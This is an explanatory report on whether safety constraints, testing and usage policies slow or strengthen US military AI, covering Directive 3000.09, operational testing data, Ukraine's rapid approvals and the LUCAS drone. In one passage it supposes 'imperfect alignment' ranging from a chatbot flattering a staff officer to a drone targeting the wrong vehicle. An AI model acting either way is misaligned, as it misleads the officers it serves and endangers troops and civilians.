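# Do Safety Constraints and Testing Weaken or Strengthen Military AI?

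## What limits are placed on military AI, and what is in dispute?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets, plan operations and guide weapons. They limit how their own people and suppliers may build, approve and use it. Some defence leaders hold that these limits reduce speed and capability, and that a rival will exploit the loss. Others hold that an AI system without such limits will fail in combat, or go unused because soldiers do not trust it.

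A safety constraint is any requirement that limits how people build, approve or use a military AI system, with the aim of preventing failure or unlawful harm. The term covers both cybersecurity checks and orders not to strike near a hospital, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from arguing about all such constraints at once. The examples here are mostly American because the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War) publishes many of its rules, so outsiders can check them.

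### Four kinds of limit

The first limit most systems face is testing and certification, which must show that a system works and is secure before a unit can receive it. Software, for example, needs an authority to operate, which is the security approval required to run on a government network. A planning tool that does well in a demonstration may still have to wait for that approval.

Weapons that choose their own targets face further rules on human judgment and senior review. In the United States, these rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A military service that wants a drone able to pick out and strike vehicles by itself generally needs three senior officials to approve the project before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops receive it.

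The law of armed conflict and rules of engagement apply to the people who use the system. The law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, a commander might require a second source of identification before a strike that the law would already permit. These orders can change from month to month while the targeting software stays the same.

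The newest limits come from commercial AI developers' usage policies, which contractually restrict what customers may do with their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the best-known case. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was reportedly willing to adapt its policy but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it refused the weapons use because current models were not reliable enough to power such weapons, though they might prove critical to national defence.

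These limits differ in who, if anyone, can lift them. A commander can quickly rewrite rules of engagement, and the Pentagon's leaders can waive or revise their own directive. Only Congress can change the statute that requires operational testing, and no official can waive the law of armed conflict. A customer who dislikes a company's usage policy has to negotiate with the company or find another supplier. A complaint about red tape may therefore concern a rule that a defence secretary could change quickly or one that the secretary has no power to change.

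### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place during design to find and fix faults. The contractor and the programme office buying the weapon do most of it. For autonomous weapons, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the work.

Operational testing puts a system in realistic combat conditions with ordinary users to learn whether it works in war. Each military service has an agency that runs these tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees them. In 2026, the Pentagon proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds.

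The standard comes from Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, and its key phrases are realistic combat conditions and typical users. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* explains that these mean scenarios typical of the system's use in combat, realistic enemy forces, and soldiers at the controls instead of hand-picked or contractor crews. Before a major programme moves to full-rate production, the director must give an opinion on whether the operational testing was adequate. Acquisition executives, not the director, decide whether to buy, and they may judge a fault tolerable.

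Operational testers assess a system's effectiveness and its suitability. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which the system accomplishes its mission when representative users operate it in the expected environment against the expected threat. Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can put the system into service and keep it there, given its reliability, maintenance and training needs, safety, and compatibility with other equipment. For example, a reconnaissance drone that finds nine out of ten enemy vehicles may well be effective, but it is hardly suitable for a platoon in a trench if only the manufacturer's engineers can restart its software after a crash.

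A good average test result can hide a serious weakness. The DOT&E report describes a Navy targeting system meant to let helicopters fire missiles at small, fast boats. On average, the test results suggested that the system met its requirements. When analysts separated the results by condition, they found it fell significantly short under some conditions. An enemy who learned which conditions those were could choose to fight under them.

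CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by Josh Wallin at a Washington think tank, identifies two difficulties particular to AI. Such systems often cannot explain why they selected a course of action, and their behaviour is sensitive to their training data. Wallin also points out that testers cannot assess a principle, such as the Pentagon's goal that its AI be "equitable", until someone turns it into a performance figure.

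### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) concludes that the newer version clarified the policy without changing much of its substance.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a person is watching and can call it off. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. For example, an operator who sends a homing missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target. Launching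 a drone to look for any tank of a given model does not count as selecting one, because the directive does not treat a type of target as a specific group.

Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Both must go through developmental and operational testing, however the Pentagon buys them, and testers must assume that the enemy will adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. If its software changes after the initial operational test, it must be tested further to confirm that the changes have not degraded critical safety features.

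The senior review is an additional step for only some autonomous weapons, held before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that test plans or results are sufficient, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

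Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles, or deployed drones by firing at incoming equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review for any other weapon in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

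The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in every decision to fire, though news reports have often said it does. A Pentagon official said at the time of the 2023 revision that it prohibits no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Congressional Research Service explains that the human judgment it requires is a decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then select and strike targets unaided. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving that ambiguity in place. The flexibility makes it hard to say how much the directive burdens programmes or how much protection it provides, since two programmes could apply the same words quite differently.

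The directive also covers less than its title suggests. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, notes that it does not bind the CIA or domestic law enforcement. Decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions, such as targets, to human commanders, are a harder case. Under the current policy, a tool that shapes thousands of strikes can face less scrutiny than a single drone that picks its own target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition.

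Two definitions in the Department of Defense directive bear on whether safety and military strength conflict. "Failure" includes the effects of jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals), so testing a weapon for safety partly tests whether an enemy can defeat it. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that never engages would not meet this standard.

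The directive ties AI in weapons to the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always follow those guidelines closely. The guidelines can therefore explain a programme's delay or success only if the programme followed them.

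The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, which leaves the January 2023 text as the latest public one. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

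### Three separate claims

People who say that a limit "weakens" a military system may mean that it delays the system, reduces what the system can do, or makes the system perform worse in combat. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Fixing a weakness that testers found in the Navy's helicopter targeting system may delay delivery, but it removes no function and should make the weapon better in the conditions where it was failing. A usage policy, by contrast, can rule out a use from the first day without delaying anything else, and the force loses combat performance only if the model would have done the forbidden job well. Rules of engagement limit when the system can be used, without changing the system or its delivery date.

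The directive requires a weapon to break off its attack or consult its operator when it cannot stay within its limits, which can reduce its capability. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, explains in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that jamming in Ukraine can cut the link between drone and pilot, and that a drone able to decide for itself would be much less vulnerable. Under the directive, a drone that has lost its link and strayed from its assigned area cannot consult its operator, so it must abandon the attack. Whether that lost capability matters in combat depends on how often the drone would have hit the right target, and Steckler reports that onboard systems still struggle to tell friend from foe or a working vehicle from a wreck.

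More capability does not guarantee better results either. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and decision-support platform. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, the system went from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, then to 5,000 once Claude was part of it. Steckler also judges that the 2026 air campaign in Iran, despite its huge scale, has not brought strategic success. The number of targets processed per day measures a system's capacity but is weak evidence of who is winning.

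Those who see the limits mainly as a drawback tend to argue first that they cause delay. The administration's AI Action Plan says the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their global lead, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. On this view, a system that arrives after the battle contributes nothing to it, and a rival that tolerates more faults will field its systems sooner and learn from using them. The argument depends on how much a few months matter and on whether faults are easy to fix once troops have the system.

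Those who see the limits mainly as a source of strength start from combat performance, and they can concede some delay. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned that an update which significantly reduces safeguards "risks friendly fire and civilian harm". In the letter itself, Gallego (2026) also warns that an incident could lead to the loss of US access, basing or overflight rights, which gives an adversary a reason to provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Steckler argues that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption, because soldiers' trust in AI will decide how widely they use it. This case depends on the limits catching faults and on soldiers noticing that they do.

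The two camps' positions overlap despite their opposing slogans. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 calls for both faster adoption and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Steckler wants to modernise testing and oversight, not eliminate them, but he also wants the Pentagon to accept more industrial and operational risk. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June for a draft bill that would write the directive's review process into law and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies.

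## Why do some defence leaders hold that these limits weaken military AI?

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth makes the fullest official case for speed in the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum he sent to its senior leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

He uses "speed" to mean both early delivery and quick revision. He wants the armed forces to give operators a system, hear back from them within days, and change it before the enemy has adjusted to the last version. Officials are to treat the length of that cycle as a decisive variable. If every round of use improves a system, a force that starts six months late also fights with a worse one.

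Hegseth's central judgement, which he says officials "must accept", is that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the term, and "imperfect alignment" could cover anything from a chatbot that flatters a staff officer to a drone that targets the wrong vehicle. He also gives no estimate of either risk.

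Hegseth then calls for the elimination of "blockers", in a list that includes data sharing, authorities to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. It is unclear whether he means that testing is a blocker or that something else is blocking it. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing among the obstacles, though he may only want tests to happen sooner, which few testers would oppose. A new board may waive requirements that do not come from statute, so the law on operational testing still applies.

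Three days later Hegseth made the same case at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas. He predicted that the "fastest innovator and iterator will be the winner", according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He complained that the department does not accept failure and therefore never learns. He announced that barriers in security approval, testing and contracting would now count as operational risks.

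That relabelling depends on a trade-off Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, in November 2025, when he told defence executives that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth presses defense execs to move faster in speech* (2025). Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that performs worse than expected. Operational risk is the chance that troops are defeated or killed because they lack something better. A unit under drone attack tonight is safer with a jammer that stops most of the drones than with a contract for one that will stop them all in 2029. Hegseth called this kind of purchase "the 85% solution". But without some testing, the buyer cannot know whether the jammer stops 85 per cent of the drones or 40.

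Support for accepting more risk to field systems faster reaches well beyond the administration. Michael Horowitz, who held a senior Pentagon post under President Biden, makes the case with Dumbacher and Kahn in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*. They argue that when the United States had an uncontested technological edge, its worst procurement risks were overspending and moving faster than the services could absorb, but that the greater danger now is falling behind, mainly to China. They write that the Pentagon has unintentionally taken on more risk in war by chasing perfection and then failing to deliver it. They also warn that the reforms could cut testing too far, because delivering a system quickly does not help if troops cannot use it.

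Hegseth argues for speed but still accepts legal limits. In the Texas speech he defined responsible AI as truthful systems that the military uses securely and within the laws that govern it. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the memorandum does not mention ethical use, yet does not explicitly withdraw the Pentagon's stated preference for human control. Much of the memorandum resembles the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models.

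### The premises behind the argument

Hegseth does not lay out his reasoning step by step, but the conclusion that limits weaken military AI needs something like these premises:

1. Military AI is a race, and will remain one for years.
2. The side that learns fastest wins it.
3. A force learns more by fielding a system than by testing it.
4. Safety constraints slow fielding.
5. Rivals do not bear the same limits.

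Even if all five are true, someone still has to judge whether the lost time does more harm than the faults the limits would have caught.

The claim that there is a race is easiest to accept where both sides are already fighting. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, visited Ukraine and heard manufacturers there talk of revising their drones every two weeks. She did not see how the United States could compete on a six-month schedule, according to The Washington Times (2026). Because such revisions continue indefinitely, a test required for every update adds a delay each time, not just once before first delivery. The most important evidence here is therefore how quickly testers can re-examine software that has changed.

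Ukraine also offers good evidence that slow learning hurts. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small drones that pilots steer by video, and later resisted drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which prevents jamming. They thought both were too low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from front-line units overrode these doubts. However, the delay came from the leaders' opinion of the drones, not from a safety constraint.

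There is a strong case that fielding teaches more than testing, because a fielded system meets the real enemy and users that operational testers try to imitate. But the military learns from a fault only if somebody notices it and somebody else acts on the report. Steckler served in a US Army squadron that paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat, yet the Army kept the pairing until 2025, more than a decade after introducing it. One reason was that junior leaders had no good way to report that it did not work. The best way to check whether fielding teaches more is to examine weapons that reached troops with serious faults, including how soon anyone found the faults and what losses they caused.

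Whether safety constraints slow fielding depends on what takes up a programme's time. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to deliver thousands of attritable (cheap enough to lose) drones within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy. The hurdles Steckler describes are old contracting routes, a selection committee drawn from the services, and two offices sharing one drone. None is a safety constraint, so cutting tests would not have helped Replicator much.

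The claim about rivals is the least developed in the official documents. Hegseth warned in Texas of "malign regimes" that would use technology for control and coercion, and said the United States was running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". These remarks concern rivals' aims and urgency. He did not say that China or Russia ignores ethics or skips testing, and most of what he said about adversaries concerned their lack of America's capital markets, entrepreneurs and two decades of combat data. A weaker form of the argument can survive without the premise that rivals face lighter burdens. If their burdens are similar, American limits leave the balance roughly unchanged, and removing them would be a way to gain a lead rather than avoid a defeat.

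### Ukraine's two-week approvals

The strongest case for fielding weapons quickly comes from Ukraine, which had no choice but to do so. Before the 2022 invasion, a new Ukrainian weapon went through factory tests, state trials overseen by a military commission, cataloguing to NATO standards and a final approval for use. This process took one to two years on average, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, by the former Ukrainian government adviser Kateryna Bondar.

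After the invasion, the government dropped everything except the final approval. A manufacturer now submits five documents, including test results. For drones and electronic-warfare equipment, a directorate of the General Staff runs whatever tests it thinks necessary and issues the approval itself, often within two weeks. Ukrainska Pravda's *Days instead of months* (2023) reports that the first drones approved under a simplified procedure got through in October 2023, in days instead of months. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* describes later changes under which a manufacturer's own quality certificate is enough for the state to buy an unmanned system, with no additional state oversight.

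In Ukraine, choice among suppliers replaces the missing scrutiny. The country had seven drone makers when the invasion began and now has more than 500, and military units can buy many drones directly. When Steckler asked a soldier about the danger of receiving equipment that fails at the front, the soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Units can do this because the drones are cheap and there are plenty of others. In effect, front-line units do the operational testing, and a maker whose product fails loses its orders.

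The approach has produced gains. CSIS reports that AI-enabled navigation and targeting software raised the success rate of low-cost drone strikes from about 20 per cent to as much as 70, partly by compensating for jamming and for unskilled or frightened pilots. Private firms added new software functions within weeks. If a peacetime approval process had delayed that software by a year, Ukrainian units would have missed most of their targets during that time. Steckler, who defends testing, accepts that in a war for national survival, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early.

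It is less clear how much of Ukraine's speed came from lighter testing. CSIS gives average times for each stage of a weapon's development:

| Stage | Before the 2022 invasion | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting requirements | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1 to 2 years | Often 2 weeks for drones; up to 3 months for other systems |
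| Contracting | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to 1 year |

Testing and approval took up roughly a tenth of the old total time. Most of the time saved came from other changes, above all handing development to private firms after decades of state monopoly and corruption. But the figures also support the case for speed, because once the other stages had shrunk, an approval that still took one to two years would have lasted at least about as long as all of them together. As the other stages get faster, a fixed testing period accounts for more of the delay. The Pentagon expects this to happen with commercial AI models.

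Ukraine's quick approvals are valid only in wartime, and officials still expect every system to go through the full testing process once the fighting stops.

### What the Pentagon can show

The Pentagon's evidence begins with office work. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots, in five months. *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026) also describes how an Army corps used the platform to write an operations order, a long document of instructions for a large force. Nine writers produced the order for an exercise in six weeks, instead of the usual six to nine months.

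That is a large saving, but we can learn little from it about safety constraints. Michael doesn't report any measure of the order's quality, and people could read the order before anyone acted on it. The 65 million prompts he reports average about 46 per user, or roughly two a week, which suggests that many of the 1.4 million users were just trying the tool out.

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136, is a better test because it has been used in combat. Each drone reportedly costs $10,000 to $55,000. SpektreWorks, an Arizona firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. The drone was used against Iran in February 2026, seven months after its public debut in the Pentagon courtyard, according to the Indiana National Guard's *Indiana Guard innovation accelerates timeline for Combat Attack System*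 (2026). CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) that a squadron was in the region by early December 2025, four months after Hegseth ordered faster fielding of cheap drones.

The seven months do not include the start of the project. Horowitz told Altman (2026), in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon*, that the idea reached him in May 2024, about 21 months before the first strike. He credits the Trump team with fielding the drone. Even 21 months is quick for an American weapon, though the engineers started from a design that Iran had already proved. Horowitz remembers no opposition on safety or any other grounds. Nobody had budgeted for such a weapon, and the services were used to buying small numbers of the best available.

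The Pentagon may also have used LUCAS in combat before finishing its tests. On 3 December 2025, the day CENTCOM announced its squadron, *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) reported that testers in Arizona were flying the drone with inert payloads and that nobody had yet built its eventual warhead. The colonel in charge of experimentation spoke of "baby steps" before safety certification. The drone was first used in combat twelve weeks later. The Marine Corps sponsored the drones in Arizona, so CENTCOM's may have been further along. If they were not, the Pentagon either armed and certified the drone in less than three months or postponed part of that work.

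The gamble seems to have worked, as far as outsiders can tell. CENTCOM's commander called the drones "indispensable". Michael said in DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut* that they "work very well so far", but he would not discuss their targets. A CENTCOM spokesman quoted in DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'* declined to say how many had flown. The few dozen drones show that the Pentagon can field a weapon fast, but with no published hit rate and only their own commanders to vouch for them, it is unclear how much that speed helped in battle. Horowitz still wants every weapon tested and evaluated to prove that it works reliably.

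### Cheap drones and autonomous ones

Ukraine's drones and LUCAS are both cheap, and a failure usually wastes little more than the drone. In Ukraine, a person also flies the drone or at least picks the target. CENTCOM describes LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously, but in December the Arizona testers had not yet started on automated target recognition, which would let the drone find its own targets. LUCAS's rapid move into combat is therefore weak evidence about AI that chooses targets.

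Steckler makes the same distinction. He argues that dropping whatever fails is a sound policy for low-cost systems under human control. An expensive aircraft probably deserves years of evaluation, because the military can't simply discard it if it performs badly. A drone that chooses its own targets may be cheap, but its mistakes can kill friendly troops or civilians, and switching to another brand afterwards can't undo those deaths.

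Ukraine's experience suggests that rules are not the main thing holding back autonomous weapons. According to CSIS, its government places no restrictions on developing or deploying AI for defence. Yet Steckler finds that no one has adopted fully autonomous systems at scale, because human pilots still outperform them and commanders tolerate less unreliability when the stakes are higher. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting.

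## Does testing delay weapons, and when is the delay worth it?

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) provides the most detailed evidence on whether testing delays American weapons. The briefing covers 115 major programmes that had fallen at least six months behind schedule. The delays ranged from six months to 15 years, and the Pentagon eventually cancelled some of the programmes.

Most of the programmes had several causes of delay. Fixing faults that testers had found contributed in 87 of the 115. Funding, scheduling or management trouble contributed in 72, and problems with manufacturing, software development or integration in 61. Problems in conducting the tests contributed in only 26 and were never the sole cause. In those 26, a target, ship, test range or trained unit was unavailable, or the instruments or procedures failed.

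DOT&E concluded in its annual report that fixing faults delays programmes and that testing only reveals the faults. For example, Spider, a landmine system that soldiers control through software, reached full-rate production seven years late, and DOT&E lists faults found in operational testing as the only cause. Developmental testers had checked the technical requirements but not whether soldiers could operate the system. In operational tests soldiers could not, and Spider needed new software, better training and five more years before it passed in November 2012. Without those tests the Army would have had Spider sooner, but its soldiers would not have been able to use it.

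DOT&E also ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each cause is associated with longer delays when the others are held constant. It reported p-values, which give the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the cause had no real effect, so a lower p-value is stronger evidence of an effect.

| Cause | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration problems | 0.001 |
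| Funding, scheduling or management problems | 0.08 |
| Critical cost overrun (unit cost at least 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original) | 0.08 |
| Faults found in operational testing | 0.11 |
| Faults found in developmental testing | Above 0.30 |
| Problems in conducting tests | Above 0.30 |

DOT&E wrote that faults found in testing "significantly affect the length of the delay", but neither kind of fault met its own significance threshold of 0.10. Faults found in operational testing narrowly missed it, and those found in developmental testing were far from it. The regression also doesn't rule out test conduct as a cause of longer delays, because with only 26 programmes it could easily miss a real effect of several months.

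### How far to trust the counts

DOT&E was defending itself in the 2014 briefing. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that year that the briefing could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. DOT&E's own staff also decided which causes to assign to each programme, and they were not always consistent. One Army system for tracking friendly and hostile forces ran late because the unit that was due to test it had been deployed. *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, an August 2011 DOT&E briefing, lists two causes and a two-year delay. That December, Michael Gilmore, then DOT&E's director, wrote in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* that the test alone had caused a one-year delay. The 2014 briefing again listed two causes. If it had listed only the test, the claim that testing was "never the sole cause" of a delay would have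 been false.

It did become false later. In the appendix to the 2017 update, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), the QF-16, a fighter converted into a flying target, is 13 months late and test conduct is the only cause listed. The broad pattern held up:

| Study | Programmes | Faults found in testing | Problems in conducting tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 67 | 56 (84%) | 8 (12%) |
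| 2014 | 115 | 87 (76%) | 26 (23%) |
| 2017 update (draft) | 134 | 102 (76%) | 33 (25%) |

Many of the same programmes appear in all three studies, so this is closer to one finding updated twice than to three separate confirmations.

A bigger weakness is that DOT&E chose programmes because they were late. It had 320 programmes on its 2014 oversight list, and it left those that had stayed on schedule out of the case studies. That sample is enough to rank the causes of delay among late programmes, but not to establish whether a programme with less testing would have finished sooner, which is what Hegseth and other critics of testing want to know.

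DOT&E also measured delay against each programme's published schedule, so if a year of testing was planned and testing took a year, that counted as no delay. Critics object to the planned time as well as to overruns. Ukraine's pre-war approval process routinely took one to two years, yet it could have shown no delay on this measure if schedules had allowed for that time.

The measure also overstates how much testing delayed weapons. For many programmes, "late" means late to reach the full-rate production decision, when troops may already have had the weapon for years. That decision slipped by more than eight years for the MQ-9 Reaper drone, but DOT&E notes that deliveries were unaffected because the Air Force kept buying a new batch nearly every year. The Army's Gray Eagle drone was four years late by the same measure, partly because the Army was rushing early aircraft to combat units. Testers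 evaluated those aircraft while the units trained to deploy, which added no time to the rapid fielding schedule.

### What outsiders found

The Pentagon's acquisition chief, whose staff buy the weapons, commissioned a separate assessment in 2011 after programme managers complained about testers. Gilmore reports that the assessment team interviewed senior leaders and found no significant evidence that testers typically impose unplanned requirements, cost or delay. The finding carries some weight because the buyers had less reason than DOT&E to reach it, but it again excludes the time that every schedule sets aside for testing.

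For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the military services which programmes had had a significant dispute with DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. The services named 42 of the 454 programmes under DOT&E's oversight in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes and judged that DOT&E had valid concerns in every one. In seven, the effects on cost and schedule were limited.

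Two of the other three disputes, over the F-35 fighter and a new version of the Navy's main destroyer, involved hundreds of millions of dollars. For the destroyer, DOT&E wanted to fire anti-ship missiles at an unmanned test ship carrying the new radar and combat system, because firing them so close to a crewed ship would be too dangerous. Preliminary estimates put the extra cost at $320 million to $470 million, some of which the Navy might recover by reusing the equipment. The third dispute was over setting off an underwater explosion near the new aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* to see what broke, which could delay the carrier's deployment by one to six months. Moving the test to the next carrier would have delayed the discovery of any weakness by five to seven years.

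Service officials told GAO that DOT&E sometimes demanded more testing than they thought necessary, and that its final approval of test plans could take a long time. GAO did not total these smaller delays. It also found that programme managers have an incentive to put off difficult tests, because a bad result can call the whole programme into question.

More recent figures suggest that some testing may save time if it comes early. In its 2020 review of weapon programmes, GAO reported that schedules grew by an average of 13.3 per cent in programmes that had tested an integrated prototype by their critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design, and by 43.2 per cent in those that had not. Part of that gap probably reflects easier programmes, which would have had a working prototype sooner anyway. But the gap also fits DOT&E's complaint that operational tests often find faults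 that developmental testing should have caught, when there was still time and money to fix them.

None of this evidence is really about AI, because the programmes are mostly ships, aircraft, missiles, vehicles and radios, and nearly all of them predate modern AI. Fixing hardware is slow, so repairs naturally cause more of the delay than tests do. If engineers can correct a model in days, a test that lasts a month becomes the main source of delay.

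The DOT&E data do include some software. The 2017 update covers five releases of a joint military planning system. Two came out on time, one was a month late and another was five months late. The military never fielded the fifth, because testing exposed critical faults and users would not accept the workarounds. Those delays are much shorter than the ones for hardware, but five months is still a long time when a rival may be revising its own software every few weeks.

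### What testing costs

Operational testing costs little compared with the weapons. Gilmore found that across 78 programmes it added an average of 0.65 per cent to the total cost of acquisition, and more than 1.5 per cent in only seven. These figures exclude developmental testing. Programmes also pay for operational testing near the end of development, when they have little money left and few ways to change their plans.

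The share was higher for programmes that were cheap overall or whose tests used up costly equipment. A test campaign that would add little to the cost of a fighter jet programme could be a serious expense for a firm with a $30 million contract for small drones, such as the maker of LUCAS.

The delay caused by testing is harder to measure, because repairs and wartime demands also affect the schedule. Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that flies from Navy ships, fell more than ten years behind schedule for full-rate production. The Navy had planned to begin operational testing of its first model, the MQ-8B, in June 2008. According to DOT&E, the aircraft was then having a mission failure about every 15 hours, against a requirement of 30, and a false alarm every 0.8 hours, against a requirement of at least four. Its software needed nine major versions by 2011 instead of the planned four.

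From 2011 the Navy sent the MQ-8B Fire Scout to Afghanistan and the Horn of Africa, although its operational test was unfinished. The deployed aircraft got spare parts first, and early fielding and funding trouble delayed the test again. In 2014 the Navy cancelled the test and turned to a new model, the MQ-8C. By late 2016 testers had only partly assessed the MQ-8C, working from land because the ships meant to carry it were not available. Fire Scout's early deployments gave commanders surveillance they wanted, but also held up the testing that critics might blame for the program's delay.

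The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD), which shoots down ballistic missiles, reached the Army ten years late. In early flight tests it missed its target six times in a row, each time for a different reason, including a contaminated battery, a connector that did not release and a software error. Two later flights succeeded, but the Pentagon halted flight testing for five years while engineers completely redesigned the missile. Flights resumed in fiscal year 2006 and mostly went well.

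After that, testing did slow THAAD. The agency responsible could not build target missiles fast enough, and two targets failed, which prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009. But the programme slipped only about two years from its 2006 schedule, so test problems can explain at most about a fifth of the ten-year delay. Even then, the Army accepted the first batteries conditionally, with some tests unfinished and known faults in the radar and launcher not yet fixed.

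### When waiting pays

Repairs cause most of the delay, but a commander could accept everything DOT&E found and still prefer a faulty weapon now to a repaired one later. An invented example helps show what the choice depends on.

Suppose a system succeeds in 50 per cent of uses today and would succeed in 80 per cent after six months of testing and repair. Units would use it at a steady rate, and nobody could fix it once it was in the field. If the need lasts *T* months and failures do no harm, fielding the system now is worth 0.5 × *T* and waiting is worth 0.8 × (*T* − 6). The two are equal at 16 months, so the force should field the current version if the war will be over in a year, but wait if it expects to need the system for five years.

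If each failure does half as much harm as a success does good, the average use of the faulty version is worth 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25, and the average use of the repaired version is worth 0.8 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.7. Waiting is then better if the need lasts more than about 9.3 months. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the faulty version is worth nothing on average and there is no reason to field it early.

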